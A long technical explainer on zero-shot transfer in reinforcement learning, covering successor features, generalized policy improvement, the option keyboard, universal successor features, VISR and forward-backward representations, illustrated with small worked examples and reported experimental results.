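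One version of the agent learned only w on each test task and acted by GPI over its four stored policies. It performed well almost immediately, when the baselines had barely begun to learn Q-values for the new task. On some tasks the baselines caught up with or overtook it after many millions of steps. A second version also learned a new policy for each test task and added it to the collection. It started equally well, kept improving, and beat the other methods on almost all tasks.

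When all rewards were positive, the new policy added almost nothing, and the agent kept alternating between the four old ones. When some rewards were negative, the agent relied mainly on the new policy. This makes sense because no object had given a negative reward during training, so none of the old policies had learned to avoid one. Even so, GPI over the old policies did considerably better than the baselines on some of these tasks.

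### When no stored policy makes the detour

The agent evaluates each available action by assuming that it will follow a single stored policy afterwards. It can therefore miss a route that requires several policies in sequence, even if it would follow that route correctly once on it.

This already happens on the fruit map if apples and berries are both worth 1. The best route from S collects the apple and then the berry, and earns 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. But moving to P is worth 0.9 under policy 1, which stops after the apple, and 0.81 under policy 2, which turns back. Moving to B is worth 1, so the agent takes the berry and the episode ends. With GPI, the agent would collect both fruits if it started in P. From S, it makes this mistake whenever an apple is worth between about 0.30 and 1.11 berries.

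The first theorem still holds because 1 is at least as much as either policy earns. As with a single policy, evaluating the improved policy would reveal the better route, but this would require further learning. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the main limitations of successor features that they do not immediately provide an optimal policy for new rewards.

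GPI can fail even when the features are good. Barreto and colleagues give an extreme case based on their 3D room. If each training task had penalized one type of object instead of rewarding it, the training rewards could still represent the same range of tasks, but standing still would be optimal in all four training tasks. GPI would then assign no value to a step towards a distant hat, because all four stored policies would stand still after that step. It would lead the agent only to objects within immediate reach.

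### The option keyboard

On the fruit map with equal weights, the agent could avoid the mistake by acting as though apples were worth 2. GPI with w = (2, 1) takes it through P to both fruits, which is also the best route when both are worth 1. An agent can give GPI weights that differ from the task's true weights, and it can change them over time.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard*, turned this into a two-level method. The stored policies are like the keys of a piano, and a choice of weights is a chord. A higher-level agent, the "player", chooses the weights, and GPI selects actions until it selects a special "stop" action. The player then chooses new weights. The player learns by ordinary reinforcement learning on the task's real reward, with the weights as its actions. GPI with fixed weights is the special case in which the player chooses weights once and GPI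 never stops.

Changing the weights lets an agent handle rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. In one experiment, an agent had to keep two nutrients within set limits by eating three kinds of food. Both nutrients fell at every step, so the best food to look for kept changing. The agent stored one policy for each nutrient, and the player chose among eight combinations, in which each nutrient could be desirable, undesirable or irrelevant. The player learned useful behaviour even when the two policies were of little use by themselves. With m nutrients there are 3ᵐ such combinations, a lot of policies to learn one by one.

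In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target that moved each time the robot reached it. The robot learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, and GPI produced the directions in between. Players that could choose from more directions took longer to learn but eventually performed better. All of them learned much faster than an agent that controlled the eight joints directly, even counting the time spent learning the three basic policies.

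Barreto and colleagues also compared GPI with a simpler way of combining skills, adding up the values of separate policies, and GPI did better. Adding values can mislead the agent by counting rewards that it cannot collect together. Suppose an agent can take an apple on the left, take a berry on the right, or walk to a junction from which it can reach either fruit but not both. If each fruit is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, the sum for the junction is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the agent prefers the junction to either fruit. With GPI, the junction's value is the maximum, 0.9, which is less than 1, so the agent takes a fruit immediately.

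A basic option keyboard does not solve new tasks instantly because its player has to be trained. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) trained a player that receives the task's weights as an input and chooses new weights in every state. They proved that, with suitable stored policies and a fully trained player, this method gives an optimal policy for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The same stored policies are also enough for other rewards for which the best action in each state is optimal for some weighted sum, but the agent has to train a new player for those rewards.

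In the experiments, half of the keyboard's training steps went to the player, so its stored policies were trained for fewer steps than those of a GPI-based method, but the keyboard still performed better. On a mining task with three features, it came close to the best possible return with two or three stored policies. On a robot arm task, its advantage grew as the number of features rose from two to eight. It also learned to collect all items of one type before any of another, a task on which a deep Q-network trained from scratch failed.

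These keyboards used features chosen by a designer. Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard*, also learned the features and task weights, in a 3D playroom with 32 training tasks such as finding an object or placing one object near another. For a new task, the player repeatedly chose a subset of the training tasks and added their weights. This keeps the weights close to known tasks, where GPI has a better guarantee. On a task that combined three placements, the agent needed over 100 million fewer steps than the baselines to reach similar performance, but no method did well with four placements.

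### When the maximum picks out errors

GPI is sensitive to overestimates because the agent acts on the highest estimated value. Suppose that on the fruit map with w = (2, 1), policy 2's successor features wrongly predict two berries for moving from S to B. The estimated value is 2, more than the 1.8 for moving to P, so the agent goes to B and gets only one berry. Policy 1's correct estimate for the same move does not help, because GPI uses only the highest estimate for each move.

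More stored policies mean more chances for such an error. If 100 policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high.

In the four-room experiment, Barreto and colleagues dealt with overestimated values by continuing to train whichever ψ had supplied the highest value. If that value was too high, the agent's experience gradually corrected it. For the robot arm, they added a constant to the rewards to make them positive, because with negative rewards an untrained network that outputs values near zero would appear better than all the trained ones.

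Unlike ordinary GPI, the player of an option keyboard can also compensate for errors in ψ, because it learns from the rewards that the agent actually receives. Alegre and colleagues point out that these errors then cause no loss, as long as some choice of weights still leads to the best action in every state.

An agent can perform perfectly with each of its policies separately and still have successor features that are too inaccurate for GPI. Carvalho and colleagues tested for this by letting the agent use GPI over all its policies on the training tasks. With exact values, GPI could not have lowered performance, because the collection included the right policy for each task. But in a version of their system that predicted each successor feature as a single number, the agent solved the training tasks perfectly without GPI and did very badly on them with it. This can happen because GPI also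 evaluates each policy with the weights of other tasks, and errors in ψ that cancelled out under the policy's own task weights can then change the ranking of the actions.

GPI performed much better when the network instead predicted a probability for each of a range of possible values and used the same parameters for all the features. Carvalho and colleagues also scaled all task weights to length 1, because large weights multiply any error in ψ. Without this scaling, GPI did worse than the separate policies even on the simpler task of finding an object.

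## One policy network for every weighting of the features

How well GPI works on a new task depends on which policies the agent has stored. On the fruit map, two policies were enough for w = (2, 1) but not for equal weights. An agent that should perform well for every weighting therefore needs a way to choose which policies to store, or a network that can replace them all.

### Choosing which policies to store

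*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) uses optimistic linear support, a method from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several rewards and a user later decides how to weigh them. Transfer with successor features is the same problem if each base feature counts as one of these rewards. The method repeatedly picks the weighting on which the stored policies might be furthest from optimal and trains a new policy for it.

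The method considers weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. On the fruit map, let x be the weight of apples and 1 − x the weight of berries. The value of any policy from S is then a straight line in x. The method starts with the weightings where only one feature counts. For x = 1 the agent might learn policy 1, which is worth 0.9x, and for x = 0 it learns policy 2, which is worth 1 − x. The better of the two values forms a V with its corner at x ≈ 0.53, where both policies are worth 0.47.

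The next step is to estimate how much a new policy could gain at this corner. The first two training runs showed that no policy can collect more than 0.9 discounted apples or 1 discounted berry, so the value at the corner can't exceed 0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 1 ≈ 0.95. With more features and more solved tasks, a linear program computes this optimistic limit.

Since the limit is well above 0.47, the agent trains on the corner's weights. It finds the route that collects both fruits, with successor features (0.9, 0.729) and a value of 0.82. The new policy's line crosses that of policy 2 at x ≈ 0.23, where both policies are worth 0.77 and the limit is 0.92. The agent trains there too, finds nothing better, and stops because no unexplored corners are left. After four training runs it has three policies. GPI no longer makes its mistake with equal weights, because under the third policy moving to P is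 worth 1.629, more than the 1 for taking the berry.

Only the corners need checking, because if no policy can improve on the stored ones at any corner, none can improve on them in between. Between two neighbouring corners, the best stored value is a straight line. The optimal value is the maximum over the lines of all possible policies, so it can only bend upwards. The gap between the two is therefore largest at one of the corners.

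The finished collection contains an optimal policy for every weighting. GPI does at least as well as any stored policy, so GPI is also optimal, but the agent could instead follow the best stored policy from the start. GPI is more useful while the collection is incomplete. In a grid world where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it, GPI over the first three policies already reproduced the best behaviour for every weighting.

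Alegre and colleagues also tested a method that always trains on the weighting where the best stored value is lowest. That value may be low because no policy can do better, and the method stopped learning too early. On a simulated robot arm with four features, optimistic linear support solved the problem after learning five policies, while the alternatives still had not solved it after 15.

The guarantee has two limits. Rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged but can't change the sign of a weight, so a designer who wants penalties has to add negated copies of the features. The number of training runs also grows with the number of policies and corners in the complete collection, which can be large.

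### One policy per feature, or all policies at once

Alver and Precup (2021) prove in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* that, under stronger assumptions, an agent with n features may need only n policies, a much smaller collection. The agent trains each policy with a positive weight on one feature and negative weights on all the others. In a grid of red and green items, it would learn one policy that collects red items while avoiding green ones, and another that does the reverse.

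Because of the penalties, each policy's successor features are zero except the one for its own feature, so GPI can pursue one kind of item without picking up others. This works only if transitions are deterministic and each feature can be collected without the others.

The theorem also concerns total reward without discounting, which is the same whether a policy collects the rewards quickly or slowly. Alegre and colleagues suggest this is why the method performed poorly when they tested it in a four-room environment with discounting.

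Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, go to the other extreme and represent every policy. For each state, they compute the set of all successor features that policies can achieve. From S on the fruit map, this set is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0.9, 0), (0.9, 0.729) and (0, 1). The agent gets (0, 0) by walking back and forth between S and P, and it can reach points between the corners by choosing a policy at random at the start.

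For a new reward, the agent looks for the point furthest in the direction of w. With w = (2, 1), that point is (0.9, 0.729), and its value is 2.529. The method can also find a policy that imitates a demonstration by looking for the point that matches the demonstration's discounted features.

The algorithm computes these sets with a Bellman equation that applies to whole sets. Every plan of H steps consists of a first action and, for each possible observation that follows, a plan of H − 1 steps, so the algorithm can build the set for longer plans from the set for shorter ones. However, the number of corners can grow very quickly. The algorithm also needs an accurate model of the environment, and Brantley and colleagues state that their implementation does not scale to large, unknown environments.

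### Universal successor features

A neural network can approximate the relation between weightings and policies without listing the policies. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, give the network a task vector z as an additional input. Its output ψ(s, a, z) estimates the successor features of a policy π_z, which the same network defines:

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, z)·z

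Each policy π_z is greedy for its own vector z. On the fruit map, z = (0, 1) should produce the policy that heads for the berry, and z = (2, 1) the one that collects both fruits. The value of π_z on a task with weights w is ψ(s, a, z)·w, so a policy can be evaluated on a task whose weights differ from its own z.

To train the network, the agent takes a recorded transition from s to s′, samples a vector z, and reduces the squared error

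‖φ(s′) + γ ψ̄(s′, a′, z) − ψ(s, a, z)‖²

where a′ is the action that π_z takes in s′ and ψ̄ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from moving too fast. The agent can reuse the same transition for any number of vectors, because φ(s′) contains what it needs to compute the reward for each of them.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) gives a simpler version of this loss, which multiplies the error by z before squaring it. The simpler loss trains only the value of each policy on its own task. That is enough for an agent that always sets z = w, but not for GPI, which also scores policies with other weights.

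The definition looks circular, since π_z depends on ψ and ψ describes π_z, but ordinary Q-learning has the same structure. Suppose that ψ satisfies its Bellman equation exactly, and write Q_z(s, a) for ψ(s, a, z)·z. Multiplying both sides of the equation by z gives

Q_z(s, a) = E[ φ(s′)·z + γ max_b Q_z(s′, b) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation for the reward φ·z, and only the optimal Q-function satisfies it. Setting z = w therefore gives the agent an optimal policy for any reward that is a weighted sum of the base features. The method also meets the strict standard of instant extraction, because the computation does not grow with the number of policies.

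For other rewards and imperfect networks, Di Ventura and colleagues bound the loss by two terms, one for the part of the reward that the features can't represent and one for the error in ψ at z = w. Unlike the bound for GPI, theirs doesn't include the distance to the nearest trained task. But a network covering infinitely many policies may describe each of them less accurately. In a grid of 104 states, where they could compute all the errors exactly, the methods they compared had similar total errors from different sources.

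### Using one vector or several

Universal value functions, an earlier method, also take the task as an input, but they output its optimal Q-values directly. Universal successor features with z = w do the same job with more structure. Borsa and colleagues also let the agent apply GPI to any set C of task vectors:

π(s) = argmaxₐ max_{z in C} ψ(s, a, z)·w

If C contains only w, the agent relies on the network to generalize to new vectors. If C contains the training tasks, the agent performs ordinary GPI over the policies for those tasks. A vector close to w may give a better policy, but the network's successor features are probably more accurate for a vector from training.

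A small example shows what the network can add. A traveller arriving in a city can go straight to the best café or the best restaurant, or accept a small penalty to explore for places that serve both good coffee and good food. The agent trains on two tasks, one for coffee and one for food. With GPI over these two policies, it never explores, because after exploring, the coffee policy would still go to the best café and the food policy to the best restaurant. GPI fails in the same way on the fruit map with equal weights.

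Borsa and colleagues trained universal successor features on the same two tasks but sampled z uniformly between them. The network learned policies for mixed preferences and behaved almost optimally on the 50-odd test tasks. The agent had collected data only for coffee and for food, and it learned the mixed policies by computing rewards for the sampled vectors.

Their main experiment used Barreto and colleagues' 3D room, again with one training task for each of the four types of object. This time the agents had to perform the new tasks without further learning. All generalized fairly well, even to negative rewards, and universal successor features did considerably better than standard universal value functions.

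However, GPI over the four training vectors did better than acting on the new task's own vector, and adding the new vector to these four sometimes made performance worse, especially with negative rewards. During training, the researchers had sampled z from a narrow normal distribution around the current task, so the network had trained on few vectors like those in the tests. When they raised the distribution's spread parameter from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent that used only the new vector almost matched GPI. A single network can therefore replace a collection of policies, but only for weightings that its training vectors cover well.

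### Features and policies from one objective

The room's designers chose features that counted objects. Touati and Ollivier point out that this limits the method, because an agent that should be able to reach any state would need one feature per goal, and infinitely many in a continuous space. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) presents VISR, a method in which the agent learns its own features and policies together, before it sees any task rewards.

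VISR rewards the agent for behaving differently under different task vectors. At the start of a stretch of behaviour, the agent draws a random unit vector w. A second network, the discriminator, predicts w from the states the agent visits, and the agent gets more reward when the prediction is better. This maximizes a lower bound on the mutual information between w and the visited states, which measures how much knowing the states reduces uncertainty about w.

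The form of the discriminator provides the link to successor features. It outputs a vector φ(s), also of length 1, and assigns each w a log-probability of φ(s)·w plus a constant. Without the constant, the agent's reward is φ(s)·w, the weighted sum that successor features require. If the agent tends to go to the top left for one w, training turns φ in those states towards that w. Going there then earns more reward under that w and less under the opposite one, so different values of w come to correspond to different regions.

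*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) gives another reason why this might produce useful features. It shows that VISR almost optimizes the expected performance on later tasks if their rewards are white noise, meaning independent random values in each state. Only the normalization of w and φ differs. Real tasks rarely have such rewards, though.

Hansen and colleagues tested VISR on 57 Atari games. The agents first played for 250 million steps without seeing the score, then for 100,000 steps with it, which they used only to estimate w by regression. They acted by GPI over w and similar vectors. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human expert is 100, the average score was 109 but the median was only 9, so a few games account for most of the average. The agents reached human level in 12 games. With random features instead of learned ones, the average was 40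 and the median 3.6.

VISR does not reward exploration, so an agent can make its task vectors easy to tell apart while staying in a small part of its environment. *APS* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) adds an exploration bonus, which is larger when the features of the new state are farther from their nearest neighbours among recently sampled states. The full reward is φ(s)·w plus this bonus, so the network's values also include expected exploration bonuses, and ψ no longer holds the successor features of φ alone.

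On 26 Atari games, APS had a median score of 59 after 60,000 steps of further training on the real score. Without that training, its median was 49, still higher than the 32 that Liu and Abbeel measured for VISR with it.

### What an episode's end gives away

This pretraining may not be fully unsupervised. The VISR agents did not see the score, but they received a signal when an episode ended. In many Atari games, an episode ends when the player runs out of lives, and players who stay alive longer usually score more. Earlier experiments with curiosity rewards withheld this signal so that the agents would not simply learn to avoid dying.

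To measure this effect, Hansen and colleagues trained an agent that received a small constant reward at every step and also saw the end of the episode. With no other information about the score, it averaged 41 and reached human level in 8 games. Before the regression step, VISR switched between random vectors, averaged 50 and reached human level in 7 games. Its average at that stage was therefore only slightly better than that of the agent rewarded for surviving.

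The regression step raised VISR's average to 109, so survival alone does not explain the final result. But the control does not show how much of what VISR learned in pretraining depended on the end-of-episode signal. Measuring that would require training VISR without the signal. Liu and Abbeel used the same evaluation setting, so the same uncertainty applies to their results.

### Modelling outcomes in the data

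Universal successor features describe the policies that correspond to sampled vectors. If the agent learns from a fixed dataset, some of these policies may lead to states that the data does not cover, and the sampled vectors may not include a good one for a later task. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, avoid choosing a family of policies. They instead learn which discounted feature sums an agent can achieve from each state by following paths in the data.

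The method trains an outcome model, which learns the distribution of possible outcomes ψ in each state, and a readout policy, which learns which action leads towards a given outcome. For a recorded transition from s to s′, the agent samples an outcome ψ′ from the outcome model's current prediction for s′. It then trains the outcome model to make the outcome φ(s′) + γψ′ more likely in s, and the readout policy to choose the recorded action for that outcome. Zhu and colleagues use diffusion models, which many image generators also use, because a state can have many very different outcomes.

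This procedure can combine pieces of separate recordings. Suppose one recording on the fruit map goes from S to the apple and stops, and another starts at the apple and continues to the berry. The outcome (0.9, 0.729) is then possible from S, although no recording contains the whole route. For a new task, the agent estimates w by regression and finds the outcome with the highest ψ·w among those likely enough under the model. The readout policy then supplies an action.

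If the environment is finite and deterministic and the data contains every transition, an exact version of the method finds an optimal policy. If transitions are random, the best outcome in the data may have been luck. For example, if one action leads to two apples a tenth of the time and to nothing otherwise, an agent that picks the best outcome may choose it over an action that always leads to one apple. The theory therefore assumes deterministic transitions, although the method also worked on maze data that Zhu and colleagues describe as having noisy actions.

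In the main tests, the agents learned from fixed datasets and then received new rewards. The table gives average returns for a four-legged robot in two mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen and a one-legged hopping robot. The last column shows the better of two methods that train on a learned world model.

| Task | Distributional successor features | Universal successor features | Best world-model method |
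|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diverse data | 631 | 394 | 418 |
| Large maze, diverse data | 359 | 215 | 244 |
| Kitchen, mixed data | 46 | 10 | 0 |
| Hopping forward | 566 | 487 | 982 |
| Hopping backward | 367 | 261 | 596 |

The advantage over universal successor features holds in all five rows, but world models did much better at hopping forward and backward. Zhu and colleagues attribute the world models' weaker results in the mazes to errors that build up as the models predict step by step.

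A separate experiment tested whether the method can combine recordings. In the data, a robot arm completed either the first or the second half of a task, but never both. The new method succeeded in 40% to 66% of attempts, while two methods that can't combine recordings never succeeded. This experiment used the task reward as the base feature, so it didn't test transfer to new rewards. For the transfer tests, the researchers used random nonlinear functions of the state as features, and the method still depends on those features being able to represent the reward.

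## Forward-backward representations

Universal successor features describe a whole family of policies with one network, but their base features must come from elsewhere. Forward-backward (FB) representations produce their own features. Touati and Ollivier approximated the visit table, for every policy in a family, by the product of two learned functions called F and B, and the features result from this approximation.

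### Counting visits to regions

The visit table needs one column per state, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, extended the table to continuous spaces by counting visits to regions. For a policy π and a region X, the successor measure is

M(s, a, X) = Pr(s₁ in X) + γ Pr(s₂ in X) + γ² Pr(s₃ in X) + …

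where s₁, s₂, … are the states the agent enters after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The region could be, for example, all postures in which a walking robot's torso is upright. If X is the whole space, every probability is 1 and the measure is 1/(1 − γ). If X is a single state in a finite environment, the measure is an entry of the visit table.

A network can't store a number for every region, but it can learn a density. Let ρ be the distribution of states in the training data. The density m is defined by

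M(s, a, dx) = m(s, a, x) ρ(dx)

where dx stands for a tiny region around the state x. It compares how often the policy visits the neighbourhood of x with how common such states are in the data. Suppose the data for the three-state loop contains each state equally often, so that ρ is 1/3 everywhere. The visits from state 1, which were 2/7, 8/7 and 4/7, then become densities of 6/7, 24/7 and 12/7.

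To evaluate the policy on a reward r, the agent averages over states x from the data:

Q(s, a) = E[ m(s, a, x) r(x) ]

For a reward of 7 in state 2 of the loop, this gives 1/3 × 24/7 × 7 = 8, the same as before. The agent doesn't need a formula for ρ because it can draw states from its data. But the density exists only if the data covers every region the policy visits.

### Two functions and a family of policies

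FB approximates the density by the dot product of two vectors of length d:

M(s, a, dx) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(x) ρ(dx)

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z)·z

As with universal successor features, each policy π_z is greedy for its own task vector z.

The forward representation F summarizes where the agent will go after taking action a in state s and then following π_z. The backward representation B summarizes how agents reach x. Their dot product is large if the agent is likely to reach x. All policies share the same B, so F has to contain everything specific to one policy. Blier and colleagues had used this factorization for a single fixed policy, and Touati and Ollivier extended it to a family of policies.

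The factorization can save a lot of space. In the environment with 10,000 states and 10 actions, F with d = 50 has 5 million numbers for one policy, compared with a billion without the factorization, and B has 500,000 for all policies together. In practice, F and B are neural networks, which also work for states that are not in the data.

### From a reward to an optimal policy

Suppose for now that the factorization is exact. The value of π_z for a reward r is then

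Q(s, a) = E[ F(s, a, z)·B(x) r(x) ] = F(s, a, z)·E[ r(x)B(x) ]

F can move outside the average because it does not depend on x. What remains inside is a vector that depends on the reward but not on the policy:

z_r = E[ r(x)B(x) ]

The Q-function of any policy π_z on the new task is therefore F(s, a, z)·z_r. When the agent sets z = z_r, this becomes F(s, a, z_r)·z_r, and by definition the policy takes the action that maximizes it. The policy is then greedy for its own Q-function, so it is optimal, as with universal successor features.

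This proves Touati and Ollivier's main theorem. If the factorization is exact for every z, then π_z with z = E[r(x)B(x)] is an optimal policy for any bounded reward r, and F(s, a, z)·z is the optimal Q-function. The theorem does not guarantee that an exact factorization exists for a given representation dimension d or that training will produce one.

The test-time computation is small. If someone scores 10,000 states from the data and d = 50, the average takes 500,000 multiplications. After that, evaluating an action takes one pass through F and 50 multiplications. If the task is to reach a single state g, the average is proportional to B(g), so the agent can set z = B(g) without scoring any states.

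The vector z is linear in the reward, so a task with rewards at g₁ and g₂ has z = B(g₁) + B(g₂). The value of the best policy is not linear in the reward, as the two-room example showed. Both can be true because F also takes z as an input and can vary nonlinearly with it. Touati and Ollivier tested this in a continuous maze by giving the agent the sum of two goal vectors, and the agent went to the nearer goal.

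The guarantee weakens gradually if the factorization is only approximate. If F·B differs from the true density by at most ε on average over x, for every s and a, the loss is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. When γ is close to 1, ε must therefore be very small for the bound to be useful. For γ = 0.98, the density averages 50, and an error of only 0.1 allows a loss of 15 times the largest reward.

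The theorem also covers only rewards that add up over steps. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give a counterexample for other goals. In an environment with one state and two actions, the goal is to use both actions equally often. The best policy chooses at random, but FB's greedy policies may all be deterministic. Their variant adds a bonus for randomness, and the length of z controls how random each policy is. For goals like this one, the agent has to search for a suitable z at test time.

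### Training without task rewards

To train F and B, Touati and Ollivier use the Bellman equation for the visit table. In terms of densities it is

m(s, a, x) = P(dx | s, a)/ρ(dx) + γ E[ m(s′, a′, x) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action of π_z in s′. The difficulty is the ratio P/ρ, which the agent doesn't know. It can't estimate the ratio by choosing a target x at random and waiting to hit it either, since in a continuous space it never will. Blier and colleagues found a way around this. Every transition does hit one target exactly, the state s′ that the agent enters, so every transition provides a learning signal.

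The error in the Bellman equation, or Bellman residual, is

F(s, a, z)·B(x) − P(dx | s, a)/ρ(dx) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(x)

where F̄ and B̄ are older copies of the networks that stay fixed during the update. The training loss is the average of its square over transitions from the data and over states x drawn independently from the same data. Multiplying out the square gives a product of F·B(x) and P/ρ. Averaging this product over states from ρ is the same as averaging F·B over next states from P, so the unknown ratio disappears. It survives only in terms that don't contain F or B, and those don't affect training. The result is

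L = E[ (F(s, a, z)·B(x) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(x))² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ] + constant

The agent can estimate every part of this loss from samples. The linear term raises F·B for states the agent entered. The squared term keeps the predictions for all other states consistent with those one step later.

We can check this on the loop. If F̄ and B̄ are zero and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the predictions from state 1, the loss for this state is (q₁² + q₂² + q₃²)/3 − 2q₂, which is smallest when q₂ = 3 and q₁ = q₃ = 0. Multiplying these values by ρ = 1/3 gives the row 0, 1, 0, the same row the visit table contained after its first update.

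*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the linear term as forcing F·B to equal 1 on observed transitions. This is misleading, because the term only pushes F·B upwards without setting a target. For the transition from state 1 to state 2 in the loop, the correct value of F·B is 24/7.

The loss determines only the product F·B, which stays the same if B doubles and F halves. Touati and Ollivier therefore apply the independence penalty from feature learning to B, pushing the average of B(x)B(x)ᵀ towards the identity matrix. This fixes the scale of B, although rotating F, B and z together still changes nothing. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) keeps the same penalty in a simplified version of FB.

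With a few discrete actions, the agent can compute F·z for each and take the highest. With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it needs a policy network that takes s and z and outputs an action. A training step in the version of Touati and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 transitions from the data and a task vector z for each of them.
2. Use the policy network to choose the action a′ in each next state, and compute the predictions of the fixed copies F̄ and B̄.
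3. Compute F·B for every pairing of a transition with a next state from the batch. The 1,024 pairings of a transition with its own next state go into the linear term, and the million or so other pairings go into the squared term.
4. Add the penalty on B and adjust F and B to reduce the total.
5. Adjust the policy network towards actions with a higher F(s, a, z)·z.
6. Move the fixed copies slightly towards the current networks.

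They repeated this a million times. They also trained two versions of F and used the lower of the two predictions, to counteract the overestimation that taking a maximum tends to cause.

Half of the task vectors were random directions of length √d. The other half were B(x) for random states x from the data, where B(x) is the task vector for reaching x. The length can stay fixed because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the best policy. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the sphere of radius √d as the usual choice for task vectors.

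The agent never receives a task reward during training, but each z corresponds to a reward that π_z is trained to maximize. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore classify FB, along with universal successor features, as "pseudo reward-free".

### Why F and B do not collapse to zero

Successor features can collapse because φ plays the role of the reward in their Bellman equation, and the network is free to change it.

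In the equation for FB, P takes the place of φ. P comes from the environment, and the network can't change it. Setting F and B to zero gives 0 = P + 0, which is false because the agent always enters some state.

The loss also shows that predicting zero everywhere is not optimal. Leaving out the constant, the loss is zero when F, B and their fixed copies are all zero. If the copies stay at zero and F·B is 1 for every pair of states, the squared term is 1 and the linear term is −2, so the loss falls to −1. Predictions that distinguish between states can lower it further. The gradient is zero when both networks output exactly zero everywhere, but this point is a saddle, and randomly initialized networks don't start there.

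### The successor features inside F

Although the agent trains F to predict visits, F also consists of successor features. Let C be the average of B(x)B(x)ᵀ over the data, and take φ(x) = C⁻¹B(x) as base features. To get their successor features, multiply the features of each state by its discounted visits and add up:

ψ(s, a, z) = E[ φ(x) m(s, a, x) ] = C⁻¹ E[ B(x)B(x)ᵀ ] F(s, a, z) = F(s, a, z)

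The two matrices cancel, leaving F. If the penalty has made C the identity matrix, the base features are B itself.

In the loop, B could be the one-hot code of each state. Then C is the identity matrix divided by 3, and φ is three times the one-hot code. The successor features of φ from state 1 are three times the first row of the visit table, or (6/7, 24/7, 12/7), which are also the entries of F.

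The task vectors also match, because regressing the reward on these features φ gives the weight vector E[r(x)B(x)], which is z_r. An agent that has trained F and B exactly is therefore using universal successor features, with features it learned during that training.

The identity also suggests an extra loss. The policies only use F·z, which should be the Q-function for the reward φ·z. Touati and colleagues added the ordinary Q-learning error for this reward to focus training on the part of F that determines actions. They report that it made only a modest difference. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) includes a similar term.

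The converse does not hold, because correct successor features for some φ need not describe visits well, as in the extreme case φ = ψ = 0. If a designer fixes B and trains only F, the method amounts to universal successor features based on B. FB also learns B, using the same loss as F, which favours the features that best predict where policies go in the long run. For a finite d, however, the optimality guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the entries of B, so FB still relies partly on the linear assumption.

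A designer can still build prior knowledge into B. In the video game *Ms. Pacman*, Touati and Ollivier gave F the screen images but gave B only the player's position. F had to predict where the player would go, but not where the monsters would be or what the screen would look like. Successor features with the two coordinates as base features could represent only rewards that rise or fall steadily across the maze. B can learn nonlinear functions of the coordinates, so FB can also represent a reward at a single spot if d is large enough.

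FB also learns more than a network trained to reach goals. With z = B(g), the product F(s, a, z)·B(x) predicts the visits to every state x on the way to g, while a goal-reaching network learns only the value of reaching g. Touati and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by training a goal-reaching network with a similar architecture and giving it weighted sums of goal vectors for new tasks. In a maze, where each task was a single goal, it reached 84% of the score of an agent trained with task rewards. For two simulated two-legged bodies, with tasks such as walking and running, it reached 17% on one body and 2% on the other.

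*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the FB loss to train behavioural foundation models. These are policy networks pretrained without task rewards, and a task vector can direct them to many tasks.

### What a short vector leaves out

The dimension d limits how much of the visit table FB can represent. In matrix form, the product of F and B has rank at most d, so it is a sum of at most d patterns, each the product of one column and one row. The singular values of a matrix measure the sizes of its patterns, and the best rank-d approximation keeps the d largest patterns. For a single policy and data that covers all states, the best F and B give this approximation of the density.

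The visit table of the three-state loop has singular values of 2, 0.756 and 0.756. The best approximation of rank one keeps only the first pattern and has 2/3 in every entry:

| Start | Exact visits to 1, 2, 3 | Rank-one visits to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.29, 1.14, 0.57 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| State 2 | 0.57, 0.29, 1.14 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| State 3 | 1.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |

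In FB terms, B is 1 in every state and F is always 2, the sum of the discounts. A reward of 7 gives z = 7/3 and a value of 2 × 7/3 ≈ 4.67 whichever state it is in, since the approximation keeps only the total reward. This value is the average of the correct values 8, 4 and 2.

The largest pattern does not help the agent choose actions here, and neither does a constant feature in any environment, because its discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ) times the constant whatever the agent does. Touati and Ollivier describe an extended version that adds to F·B a separate term that may depend on the state but not on the action. F·B then only has to represent the differences between actions.

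As the dimension d increases, the approximation captures large-scale differences in reward location first and finer ones later. In a grid of four rooms, Touati and Ollivier found that an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal. The estimated values were blurred across neighbouring squares, much more so than with d = 75.

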